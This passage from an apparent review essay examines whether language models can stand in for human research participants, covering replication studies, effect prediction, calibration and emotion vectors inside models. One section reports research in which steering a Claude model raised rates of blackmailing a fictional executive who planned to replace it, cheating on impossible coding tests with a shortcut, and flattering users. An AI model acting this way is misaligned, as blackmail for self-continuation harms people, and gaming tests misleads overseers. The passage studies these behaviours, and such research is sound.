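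Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, gave some of these studies to GPT-3.5, which is now mainly of historical interest. On some questions with no correct answer, the model gave the same answer almost every time, as if there were one. Park and colleagues called this the "correct answer" effect. It made some of the studies impossible to analyse, because an effect size such as Cohen's d is undefined when the standard deviation is zero.

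Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, then asked whether models could distinguish studies that replicate in people from those that don't. They used the 14 text-only studies from Many Labs 2, of which nine had replicated and five had not. They ran GPT-4o and three small open models 1,000 times per condition at several temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. They conclude that the models show promise, mainly because their answers rarely showed effects in the studies that had failed to replicate in people.

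The published success rates allow us to work out the number of studies behind them. The totals vary because the researchers discarded studies with too many unusable answers:

| Model and temperature | Showed the effect where it had held up in people | Showed the effect where it had failed in people |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 1.0 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 4 |
| GPT-4o, 0.5 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-4o, 1.0 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
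| Llama 3 8B, 0.1 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

Llama had no false positives in the last row, but it showed almost no other effects either. When a model's answers varied too little to calculate an effect, Saynova and colleagues counted that as finding no effect. If the study had failed with people, the model was therefore scored as correct, even though it would have given the same answer whatever the study was about.

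Their main measure of success, F1, combines how many of the real effects a model finds with how many of its findings are real:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false positives + misses)

Mistral's F1 score of 0.77 was the best among settings that left more than a few studies to analyse. But simply calling all 11 of Mistral's studies replicable would give 7 hits, 4 false positives and no misses, for an F1 of 14 ÷ 18, or 0.78. So this comparison offers little evidence that the models can recognise findings that won't hold up. GPT-4o's false positives went from one in three to three in four when the temperature changed from 0.5 to 1.0, but the numbers are so small that one or two studies account for the whole difference.

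Wong and Maier report a much worse result for studies from the same project in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*. In their pilot, each simulated participant had a persona with demographic details and psychological traits. The percentages they report correspond to agreement with Many Labs 2 on five of the nine studies that had replicated in people and one of the seven that had not. Without personas, the models agreed on one of six studies that had replicated and none of seven that had not.

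The two results conflict, perhaps partly because the studies were scored differently. Wong and Maier's total falls from 16 studies to 13 without personas, which suggests that they left out studies they couldn't analyse. Saynova and colleagues instead counted a lack of variation as a null result. Personas did make answers less uniform, raising the average variance by a factor of 2.4. But Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated survey respondents still portray some opinions as nearly universal.

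### Predicting results that nobody had published

All the models in these comparisons could have learned about the experiments in training, since the results were public. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues looked for experiments where this was impossible. Their study assembled 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The first version, from 2024, included 105,165 participants, and the version since published in Nature includes 119,330 participants and 469 effects.

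The researchers described a respondent to GPT-4, showed it the text from one condition, and asked how that person would answer. They took the difference between its average answers in two conditions as its prediction of the effect. These predictions correlated at about 0.85 with the real effects, and the correlation stayed high for experiments that had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 did about as well as the pooled guesses of human forecasters. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that combining its predictions with people's was more accurate than using either alone, so the two must make somewhat different mistakes.

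The unpublished experiments are good evidence against recall. GPT-4 can't have repeated results that were not in its training data, and a looser memory of similar experiments is a much weaker form of contamination. But GPT-4 still had to read the materials, and a message about vaccination usually makes clear what the reader is supposed to do, whether or not anyone has published its effect. The human forecasters, who hadn't memorised the results either, did as well as GPT-4 by reading the materials and using what they knew about people, which also suggests that the materials hint at the results. They were in nearly the same position as Orne's control subjects, who learned about a procedure without going through it.

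GPT-4 does seem to have had some idea of which messages work, though, as well as of what they were meant to do. The simplest version of the worry is that it only worked out what each message was for and predicted that it would succeed. If it had done that, it couldn't have distinguished strong effects from weak ones so well. The experiments averaged about 1,700 participants each, so effects close to zero probably weren't the result of small samples.

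A second archive is a harder test because each of its 15 megastudies compares many interventions for the same purpose. If all the interventions are supposed to increase vaccination, for example, knowing the purpose doesn't help to rank them. GPT-4's predictions were less accurate here, though still about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of experts.

GPT-4 again exaggerated the effects, predicting sizes about twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley. Doubling every prediction leaves a correlation unchanged, so the correlation can be 0.85 even if nearly every predicted size is wrong. This hardly matters for choosing which of several messages to try first, but it matters a great deal for deciding how many participants to recruit, because detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

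### From old experiments to new ones

When a model reproduces the results of known experiments, researchers may be tempted to use it where no human results exist. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this approach "validate-then-simulate", a term they take from Kozlowski and Evans. A researcher shows that a model agrees with people in some experiments, then treats its answers in related experiments as if they came from people. Some researchers have extrapolated a long way, arguing that because a model agrees with people in trust games, it is suitable for studying human trust in general. CENTAUR's developers claimed that it can simulate any experiment that someone can describe in words.

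Researchers also sometimes count a result in the model's favor whether or not it matches what they expected. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of consumer preferences in which GPT bought less as prices rose, as economic theory predicts, and the researchers took this as a good sign. At some prices it bought more, and they considered this promising too, because it left room for discovering new phenomena.

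Hullman and colleagues' main objection is that agreement in one set of experiments provides no guarantee about the next. In a blog post on the paper, *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman summarises what it would take to replace people's answers with a model's. Roughly, the model must not have met the materials in training, and its errors must not be related to whatever the researcher is studying. The second condition is hard to meet, because an experiment measures a difference:

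error in the effect = error in the treatment condition − error in the control condition

Suppose people average 50 out of 100 in the control condition and 52 in the treatment condition, and a model averages 49 and 54. Each of the model's averages is within two points of the human one, but its treatment effect is 5 points, compared with 2 for people. Materials that make the hypothesis obvious are likely to cause this kind of error, because they push a model's answers up in one condition and down, or not at all, in the other.

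The objection applies most to research meant to confirm a hypothesis. Hullman and colleagues accept that simulations can help researchers spot confusing instructions or choose which experiment to run on people, tasks in which a mistake does less harm.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether language models that give lifelike answers also estimate treatment effects accurately. They used an experiment on 11 ways of encouraging concern about climate change, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku received profiles of real participants and predicted each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and environmental action. Li and Ji compared the language models with two ordinary regressions.

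On a 100-point scale, the models missed individual answers by 24 to 26 points on average, and the regressions by 23 to 24. For the effects of the interventions, the models were off by about 9 points and the regressions by a little over 4. The regressions had the advantage of being trained on real answers to the same questions. The models were hardly better at predicting effects in countries where they predicted individual answers well (the correlation was 0.10).

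Li and Ji also tried to improve the prompts. When they gave the models examples of how similar people had answered, all three models came closer to individual answers, but their predictions of effects became less accurate in eight of nine cases. In another prompt, Li and Ji told the models to reason with value-belief-norm theory, which explains environmental behaviour by a person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation. This made the predicted effects more accurate in eight of nine cases.

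The simulated answers also became much more orderly than real ones, which weakens this apparent success for the theory. Among the human participants, the correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was only 0.11, compared with 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers to the ordinary prompt and 0.75 when the prompt included the theory. A researcher using this simulation to study whether beliefs lead to action would have found strong support for an idea that the prompt had supplied.

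The models' attitude predictions mostly followed the argument in the text. When Li and Ji rewrote an intervention about the scientific consensus to reverse its persuasive force, GPT-4o-mini's predicted effect on belief fell by about 4.5 points. Its predictions about action rose or fell with no consistent relation to the new argument. Readers can easily tell how a text about climate science is meant to change beliefs, but it is much harder to tell whether anyone will act on it.

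### How large an effect, and for whom?

Hoq and Weninger ran a newer model, GPT-5.2, on an experiment whose materials nearly supply the answer. In the human version, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some also saw an AI system's label for each headline, ranging from "Inaccurate" to "Accurate". The models simulated the same participants, with the same headlines and labels.

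The first two rows below are partial η², roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for once the analysis has set aside the other factors. The second row is about moderation, which means that an effect differs between groups of people, in this case liberals, moderates and conservatives. The third is the difference in points between ratings of headlines that suited the participant's own politics and headlines that suited the other side:

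| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of seeing verdicts | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.168 |
| Difference in that effect by politics | 0.002 | Negligible | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| Own side's headlines minus other side's | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | About 0 |

Verdicts changed the ratings of all three models, as they did people's. A study that checked only for a significant effect would have counted Llama as a match, even though its effect was more than 50 times the human one. GPT-5.2 was much closer to people, and its changes in rating correlated 0.86 with theirs across 63 combinations of headline, politics and verdict. Some of that correlation must come from raising ratings after "Accurate" and lowering them after "Inaccurate", which takes no knowledge of people. But GPT-5.2's changes were also about the same size as people's, and the labels didn't specify a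 size.

So the exaggerated effects in Cui and colleagues' library may be partly due to the use of 2024 models. One experiment with one strong model is not enough to establish this. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 9B are also very small, so the table can't separate the effects of a model's age and size. Nobody appears to have repeated all 156 experiments, including those with null results, with the strongest models of 2026.

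Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, extended the comparison to groups that discuss a decision before making it. They used three foreign policy experiments, including one in which participants judged the same proposal more or less favourably depending on who had made it. GPT-4o's effects went in the same direction as people's in all three experiments when participants decided alone, and in five of six comparisons when they decided in groups. However, the human results had been public since 2022, and one of the tasks was a version of the textbook framing problem about a disease. Zhu and colleagues recommend such simulations for choosing which treatments to test on people, but found that the simulated effects could be the wrong size.

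Researchers can also use a model without trusting it, if they collect some human answers to the same questions. Hullman and colleagues favour this approach, called statistical calibration. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

calibrated average = model's average over many cases + average of (human answer − model's answer) over the cases that both answered

If the model exaggerates an effect by 3 points among the shared cases, the second term subtracts 3 points. The estimate is then correct on average even if the model is strongly biased, provided the shared cases are representative of the rest. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when several methods of this kind make results more precise, and how to divide a budget between human participants and model predictions.

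Hullman reports that the gains in existing demonstrations were equivalent to adding at most about 15% more participants, even with far more simulated answers than human ones. She suggests that this is partly because people's behaviour in experiments varies too much for any model to predict it very well. Calibration also works the same way whether a model's answers come from something like human motivation or from guessing what the researchers expected, so its success is not evidence for either.

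## Emotion representations inside models

Statistical calibration uses only a model's answers. Researchers who can also record the model's internal activity can look for a pattern that corresponds to fear or anger, then change it and see whether the model behaves differently. This approach needs no multiple-choice options and often no scoring key, but researchers still have to find the pattern for fear, usually by having the model read text about frightened people.

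Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. They report that the model's representations of emotions are arranged in a way that "mirrors human psychological structure", and that changing these representations affects how often the model cheats or blackmails someone. The first finding depends much more on the test materials than the second does.

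### How to make an emotion vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes several thousand numbers, called activations, for each token. These numbers form a vector, which we can think of as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a student who learns that a scholarship application was denied. This produced 205,200 stories. They told Claude to convey the emotion through actions, physical sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances, without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms.

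The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the character's emotion should be clear. Then they calculated:

emotion vector = average for that emotion's stories − average for all the stories

The stories for each emotion covered the same 100 topics, so the subtraction mostly removes the effect of topics such as scholarships and leaves what distinguishes, for example, desperate characters from the rest. The researchers also removed the main patterns in emotionally neutral dialogues. Most of their results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

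They used the vectors in two ways. One was to measure how far the activations for a new text point in the direction of "desperate". The other was to push the activations in that direction while the model works, which is called steering:

new activations = old activations + strength × usual length of the activations × direction of the emotion vector

A strength of 0.05 therefore adds a push 5% as long as the activations usually are.

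Sofroniew and colleagues note that the same method could produce vectors for hunger or physical soreness. A hunger vector would not show that the model was hungry. Likewise, the existence of a "desperate" vector shows only that the model distinguishes stories about desperate people from other stories.

### Valence and arousal

The researchers used principal component analysis to see how the 171 vectors relate to each other. This method treats each vector as a point. The first principal component is the line along which the points are most spread out, and the second is the line at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining spread. The method uses only the positions of the points, not the meanings of the emotion words, so researchers interpret each line by looking at the emotions at its two ends.

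The first component ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, resembling valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. The second separated serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones, resembling arousal, or how stirred up a person is. Psychologists often describe human emotions with these two dimensions. In 1977 James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published people's ratings of emotion words on both dimensions, and 45 of those words were also on the Anthropic list. For these 45 words, the first component correlated 0.81 with human valence ratings and the second 0.66 with arousal ratings.

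The two components account for only about 41% of the variation among the vectors, so most of the differences between emotions in the model lie outside them.

The design also makes some of the resemblance likely, because the researchers chose the words and asked for stories that express them. Even without the word "joyful", a story about a joyful person will probably mention laughter, and a story about a terrified one may mention trembling. Almost any system that registers what the stories contain will group the pleasant ones together. The instructions also asked for physical sensations, such as a pounding heart or heavy limbs, which are good clues to arousal. The human figures are ratings of words, so the study compares what people take the words to mean with how a model represents stories written to illustrate them.

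Sofroniew and colleagues say much of this themselves. They did not find the arrangement "particularly surprising", thought a simple model of word meaning might produce something similar, and treated the result as a sanity check on their vectors.

### The embedding-layer baseline

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, tested that expectation on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. A base model has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. Claude wrote another 205,200 stories from the same instructions. Hollowell read 300 of them and found that 298 clearly conveyed the intended emotion and none used the banned word.

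Before its first layer, a model looks up each token in a table of fixed vectors called static embeddings. In this table, "bank" has the same vector in a story about a river as in one about a robbery. Hollowell averaged the table's vectors for the tokens in each story, ignoring their order, and then made emotion vectors as before. This is a shallow baseline, because the network does no processing at all:

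| Correlation with human ratings | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma, two thirds of the way through | Gemma's embedding table |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component and valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Second component and arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

Much of the arrangement was already in the table. "Afraid" and "scared" had a similarity of 0.96 in the table and 0.99 in the later layer (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). Across all 171 emotions, the table's pattern of similarities matched the later layer's at 0.88, about as well as the patterns in the first twelve layers did.

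For valence, the result that "mirrors human psychology" partly reflects vocabulary. Stories about pleasant and unpleasant emotions use different words, and those words have different vectors before the network processes any text. Similarity scores predicted survey answers from the questions' wording in much the same way. The network does strengthen the match with human ratings. The squared correlations imply that the first component explains 52% of the variation in human valence ratings in the later layer, compared with 23% in the embedding table.

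Hollowell's replication also makes it less likely that the arrangement came from some habit peculiar to Claude, which both wrote and read the stories in the original study. Gemma arranged the emotions in much the same way when it read stories by Claude.

Arousal was the exception, and Hollowell concludes that the network has to build it. If so, arousal would be better evidence than valence of something beyond vocabulary. However, the baseline checks only whether arousal is the second component, and arousal could be spread over several components. At Gemma's layer 26, the second component alone had a correlation of 0.41 in absolute value with human arousal ratings, while the second and third together reached 0.71. The table's arousal figure also rises from 0.18 to 0.28 without the step that removes patterns found in neutral dialogues.

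The arousal result depends on the word list too. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation between the second component and arousal fell to 0.43. Hollowell therefore doesn't count arousal as replicated, although 0.67 is almost exactly Anthropic's figure. This seems right, because if removing words moves arousal off the second component, its place there depends partly on which words the researchers chose.

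The word list also leans negative, which explains a similar tilt in Gemma. There, 93 of the 171 emotions fell on the negative side of the valence component, and human ratings of the same words predict at least as many on that side. Without that comparison, the tilt could have been mistaken for a gloomy tendency in the model.

### Who wrote the stories?

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested the effect of the stories directly. They had two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write a set of stories about the 171 emotions, and then had both models read both sets. These are the highest correlations they found at any layer:

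| Model that read the stories | Model that wrote them | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.43 |

Changing the writer had little effect on the valence correlations, but both readers' arousal correlations more than doubled when Gemma wrote the stories. A study that used only Apertus's stories could have concluded that these models barely represent arousal. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more bodily cues, but they have not yet analysed the texts. If they are right, the arousal correlation partly measures how vividly the writer described physical sensations, as it was instructed to do.

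The figures in the table are hard to compare with Anthropic's because Van der Ben and colleagues used only 9 stories per emotion instead of 1,200 and took their human ratings from a different source. Choosing the best of 31 or 40 layers also inflates the results. The difference between the two writers is more trustworthy because it appeared in both models.

The choice of layer mattered even for valence. When Gemma-4-E4B read its own stories, the correlation fell from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17. It was 0.10 at layer 28, which is two thirds of the way through the model's 42 layers, the depth Anthropic chose. A researcher who looked only at that depth would have reported that valence was not the main dimension of this model's emotions. The overall arrangement of the vectors changed much less between layers, so they probably still contained the information about valence, although valence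 was no longer the direction in which they differed most.

### Readings on other texts

A stricter test of an emotion vector is to measure it on text that wasn't written to express that emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with a message from a user who has taken some Tylenol, feels great, is no longer in pain, and wants help getting more. The dose is 1,000 mg in one version and a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other. The rest of the message, including its cheerful tone, is the same. The reading on the "terrified" vector showed no clear difference between the versions in the early layers, but in later layers it was higher for the dangerous dose, most clearly just before the model's reply.

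Averaging the embedding table's vectors would hardly distinguish these messages, so the vector must respond to more than vocabulary. The result also differs from those for Schröder and colleagues' moral scenarios, where GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly moved when a changed word reversed the meaning. But a model that understands overdoses and prepares a worried reply would produce the same reading, so the result doesn't show that the model is terrified.

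The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state. Someone who has just received terrible news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas Claude's emotion vectors mostly reflected whichever emotion mattered for the next few words. So they generated dialogues in which a character had an emotion but might hide it or talk about something else, and trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activations. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the classifier picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing.

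On ordinary documents, however, the classifier gave its strongest readings on passages with little discernible emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. If they had tested it only on more dialogues from the same source, they could have reported that Claude has lasting emotional states.

Hollowell ran Gemma's emotion vectors on 47,274 documents from public collections. The passages with the highest readings were mostly emotional, but for 53% of the vectors, the token with the single highest reading was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a word such as "the". This happened with 66% of random vectors, so the emotion vectors did only modestly better than chance.

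Sixteen vectors for kinds of fear also gave their highest readings at many of the same places. Hollowell took the top 20 places for each vector, 320 in all, and found only 72 different ones. Hollowell says the fear family behaves as "a single racing-heart detector". The stories may contain racing hearts because the instructions for writing them asked for physical sensations.

Hollowell also found that emotions with similar vectors tended to have high readings on the same tokens of ordinary text. The two patterns of similarity correlated at 0.91, which Hollowell presents as a check that the arrangement is not just an artefact of Claude's stories. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two vectors that point in nearly the same direction give nearly the same reading on any text, whatever they represent. If activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between two vectors'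 readings would exactly equal the similarity of the vectors. A better check would compare the result with that of 171 meaningless vectors that have the same angles between them. If those also scored 0.91, the result would not be evidence about emotion.

By contrast, one test on Gemma failed. Sofroniew and colleagues had written twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog has died. In Gemma, the intended emotion's vector never had the highest reading. After Hollowell adjusted for each vector's usual level, the intended emotion was among the top 15 every time, but Hollowell didn't count this as a success because the adjustment was added after seeing the failure. The measurements also came from the end of the user's message, where readings had predicted the reply less well in Claude too.

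More stories from the same instructions would not necessarily make the vectors more general, because a vector can stay nearly the same across different items and still depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied vectors meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Two vectors made with the same wording but different test items had a similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 when the wording differed.

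Sofroniew and colleagues partly addressed this problem by making new vectors from dialogues between a person and an AI. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion gave readings similar to those of the story vectors. The vectors for the other speaker's emotion pointed in directions almost unrelated to the current speaker's, even though the 171 emotions were arranged in much the same way relative to one another in both sets. So Claude has no single direction for "anger", and researchers have to decide which speaker's anger to look for.

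### What steering changed

None of these readings shows that the model uses the vectors for anything. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this by steering the model with them. Before steering, they had Claude choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The reading for "blissful" on an activity's description had a correlation of 0.71 with the activity's score. A correlation was almost inevitable, because the descriptions themselves make some activities sound good and others terrible.

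Then they steered the model while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. Steering towards "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering towards "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these shifts would change an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally attractive one from 50% to about 77% and 15%, respectively. The vectors therefore affect the model's choices. But the researchers applied them to the words describing the activity, so the effect may resemble adding "delightful" to the description more than putting the model in a good mood.

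The experiments on misbehaviour used scenarios less like the original stories. In one, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a company. Alex learns from emails that another system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair, which Alex could use to blackmail him. The researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

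In another experiment, the model has to write code that passes tests no honest solution can pass. One task asks it to add up lists of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The test lists happen to be regular sequences, so the model can pass by using a shortcut formula that would give wrong answers for many other lists. These are the results for the two examples, with a steering strength of 0.05:

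| Steering | Blackmailed Kyle | Used the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven coding tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it.

The way the researchers made the vectors doesn't guarantee these results. They made the "desperate" vector from stories about scholarships, neighbours and family secrets, and nothing in the calculation determines how steering with it will affect a programming task. It could have had no effect, ruined the code or made the model give up. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate of blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on valence, and steering in an arbitrary direction doesn't always raise the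 rate. Steering towards "angry" raised the rate at first, but stronger steering lowered it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

A deflationary explanation fits the blackmail result better than the coding result. The emails include a man begging a colleague to keep his secret, and in one version the model has seven minutes left before it loses much of its access. A desperate character in a thriller would probably use the secret, and the steered model's reasoning was openly frantic. Telling the model that Alex was desperate might have had a similar effect, just as Bose's agreeable personality description made models conform. In the coding example, however, steering towards "desperate" increased cheating with no visible sign of desperation in what the model wrote, so writing like a desperate person can't have led it to cheat.

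Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them inappropriately, and steering away from these vectors made the model harsher. One user thought that their paintings predicted disasters. The unsteered model suggested that the user was noticing coincidences, but when steered strongly towards "loving" it called the paintings a gift and told them not to fear it. A loving character might well be expected to say something encouraging, so this is less surprising than an effect on code.

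Sofroniew and colleagues call their finding "functional emotions", meaning behaviour that is modelled on that of people under an emotion's influence and produced partly by representations of emotion concepts. They say this doesn't imply that the model feels anything. Steering comes closer than Dana's story to meeting Borsboom and colleagues' causal standard of validity, because it changes something inside the model instead of the wording. But it changes the model's representation of desperation, which the model also uses for the user and for fictional characters. A model that had learned from human writing what desperate people do, and acted accordingly, would give the same results.

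The experiments also had no human comparison for the impossible coding tasks, so the results show that "desperate" increases cheating in Claude but not whether the increase is humanlike. Hollowell and van der Ben and colleagues did not steer their models, so their replications support only the finding about how the emotions are arranged.

### Looking for appraisals

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) looked inside models for the appraisals that are supposed to determine emotions. For their materials, people had described 6,800 events from their own lives, named the emotion they felt and rated their appraisals. One person labelled "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" as pride, and gave it the highest rating for pleasantness and the lowest for other-agency, the degree to which someone else was responsible.

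The models chose the writer's emotion from 13 options. They were right about 40% of the time or more, compared with about 50% for human readers. Tak and colleagues then kept only the events where the model's answer matched the writer's. This is reasonable for studying how a model arrives at an answer, but it excludes the disagreements, so the later results can't show how humanlike the model's judgements are in general.

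They did the appraisal experiments on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model with 16 layers. At each layer, they fitted a vector for each appraisal to the writers' ratings:

predicted rating = appraisal vector · activations + constant

Emotion vectors fitted to the same events lined up with the appraisal vectors as appraisal theory predicts, with pleasantness close to joy, for example. This test was unlikely to fail, because the writers who reported joy had also rated their events as pleasant, and vectors fitted to two things that occur together tend to point in similar directions.

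In a harder test, Tak and colleagues steered the model. They removed the part of each appraisal vector that overlapped with the other appraisals, added the remainder to the model's activations, and recorded which emotion the model chose. At layer 9, adding pleasantness produced more joy and pride. Adding other-agency produced more anger, and subtracting it produced more guilt. When they added pleasantness and subtracted other-agency together, the model chose pride more often and never chose joy. A vector that represented only valence couldn't have separated pride from joy, so the model was using something more specific.

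This still doesn't show that the model computes an appraisal first and derives the emotion from it. Tak and colleagues removed each appraisal's overlap with other appraisals but not with emotions, so the pleasantness vector may partly be a joy vector. Information about appraisals and emotions also became readable around the same middle layers, so it's unclear which comes first. They accept that the appraisals may only be correlated with the emotions, or that the emotions may influence the appraisals.

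The test could have failed, though, and in other layers it did. Adding pleasantness in the early layers made joy and pride less common, even though the appraisal and emotion vectors lined up best there. Adding it in the last layers had little effect. A humanlike arrangement of vectors and an effect on behaviour are therefore separate findings. The choice of words, stories and ratings can produce much of the arrangement before anyone tests it. Those choices affect which vector a researcher gets, but they don't settle in advance what the model will do when the researcher steers with it.

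## Designs in which agreement could have failed

Most researchers can't intervene on the internals of a commercial model, but they can choose test materials that allow its answers to differ from people's. A theory can enter a study through the scenario text, the answer options, the scoring key, the human comparison or the training data. Each route needs a different remedy, and each remedy only partly solves the problem.

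### Repairing the materials

Researchers can keep a theory out of the scenario text by having other people write it, as CAREBench did by collecting events from people's lives. *The Appraisal Basis of Anger* (Kuppens, Van Mechelen and colleagues, 2003) did this in research on people. Participants described recent unpleasant situations in which, for example, unfairness was present or absent, and then reported which emotions they had felt. The researchers still chose to ask about unfairness, however. Researchers who write their own stories can give the facts and leave out the theory's terms. Dana's story could say that the panel gave the job to the director's cousin, without saying what she thinks of it. This doesn't remove ordinary associations, since many angry complaints about hiring probably mention a director's cousin.

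Instead of supplying answer options, researchers can let people and models answer in their own words. Raters then code the answers without knowing which version of the story each one belongs to, or whether a person or a model wrote it. Hiding who wrote an answer is difficult with full sentences, because models often have a recognisable style, but much easier if everyone gives at most three words. The raters still have to decide whether "cheated" counts as anger, so the coding rules depend on some theory.

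Open answers also don't help if people understand the question differently. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, give the example of a survey question about trust in scientists. A scientist who answers it is rating her own group, while someone who thinks science has become politicised is answering a question about politics, and both may choose the same point on the scale. Their software has 50 simulated participants reason through a draft questionnaire, then looks for conflicting interpretations. This use of language models is sensible because a conflicting interpretation is worth checking even if no real person has suggested it. But real people may still interpret a question differently when all the simulated participants interpret it the same way.

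The scoring key should come from people and include the spread of their answers, since a model can match every most common answer and still represent people badly. *Beyond Averages* (2026) applies this to shopping, comparing how often people and models buy, which brand they choose and how much they buy. Even with a human key, an item is too easy if its story makes the answer obvious, because nearly everyone will choose that answer and a model with only good reading comprehension will match the whole distribution.

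Comparing a model with people is most useful where people depart from the theory. *Compassion meditators show less anger, less punishment, and more compensation of victims* reports that long-term meditators were less angry than a control group about unfair divisions of money, although both groups rated the fairness of the divisions about equally. In research reviewed in *Understanding the Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits*, people prone to negative emotions reacted to a drop in fairness with larger increases in fear, sadness and guilt as well as anger. A model that had learned only that unfairness makes people angry would get both cases wrong. Null results, such as the missing effect of choice in the tuition-fee experiment, are useful for the same reason. But a model may have been trained on reports of the exceptions too, and some null results are mistaken.

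Writing new test items is the obvious remedy for contamination, though a new story can still have a familiar plot. Lin advises against reusing well-known items word for word, and suggests comparing versions that mean the same but share few words. If a model does much better on the familiar version, it has probably retrieved something from training. Running each item with three prompts, one that names the study, one that names the wrong study and one that names none, shows how much the answers depend on the study named. Even without a name, a model may recognise the experiment.

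### Baselines and reversals

A shallow baseline shows how much agreement the test materials produce by themselves. If a program that measures word similarity agrees with people on 80% of items and a language model agrees on 85%, only the last five percentage points need further explanation. Hollowell's embedding-table test took this approach with emotion vectors.

Keeping only the items that the baseline gets wrong makes the baseline look worse than it is. On two-choice items, it would score 0%, while a coin toss would average 50%. It is better to choose the items first, run the baseline on all of them, and report separately how the model does on the ones the baseline gets wrong. Doing well on those items would show only that the model uses more than word similarity, and it could still be a very good reader with no emotions.

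Small rewordings that reverse the expected answer are another check, because they leave most word associations in place. Lin cites a false-belief task on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the object went *on* a box instead of *in* a box. As the moral scenarios showed, the new sentence should be as natural as the old one, or the model may treat it as a typing error. People also need to answer both versions, since a change that looks decisive to the researcher may not affect their answers. The model's score on the new version should be compared with the score it would get by repeating the original answers.

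### What did she mean by "why"?

Checks like these can rule out simple explanations of agreement, but they don't show which psychological theory describes the answers best. For that, researchers need items on which rival theories predict different answers. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, used such items to study how people interpret questions. They begin with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was supposedly asked why he robbed banks and replied "because that's where the money is". The questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks instead of robbing nothing, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of other places. The unstated alternative in a question like this is called the foil.

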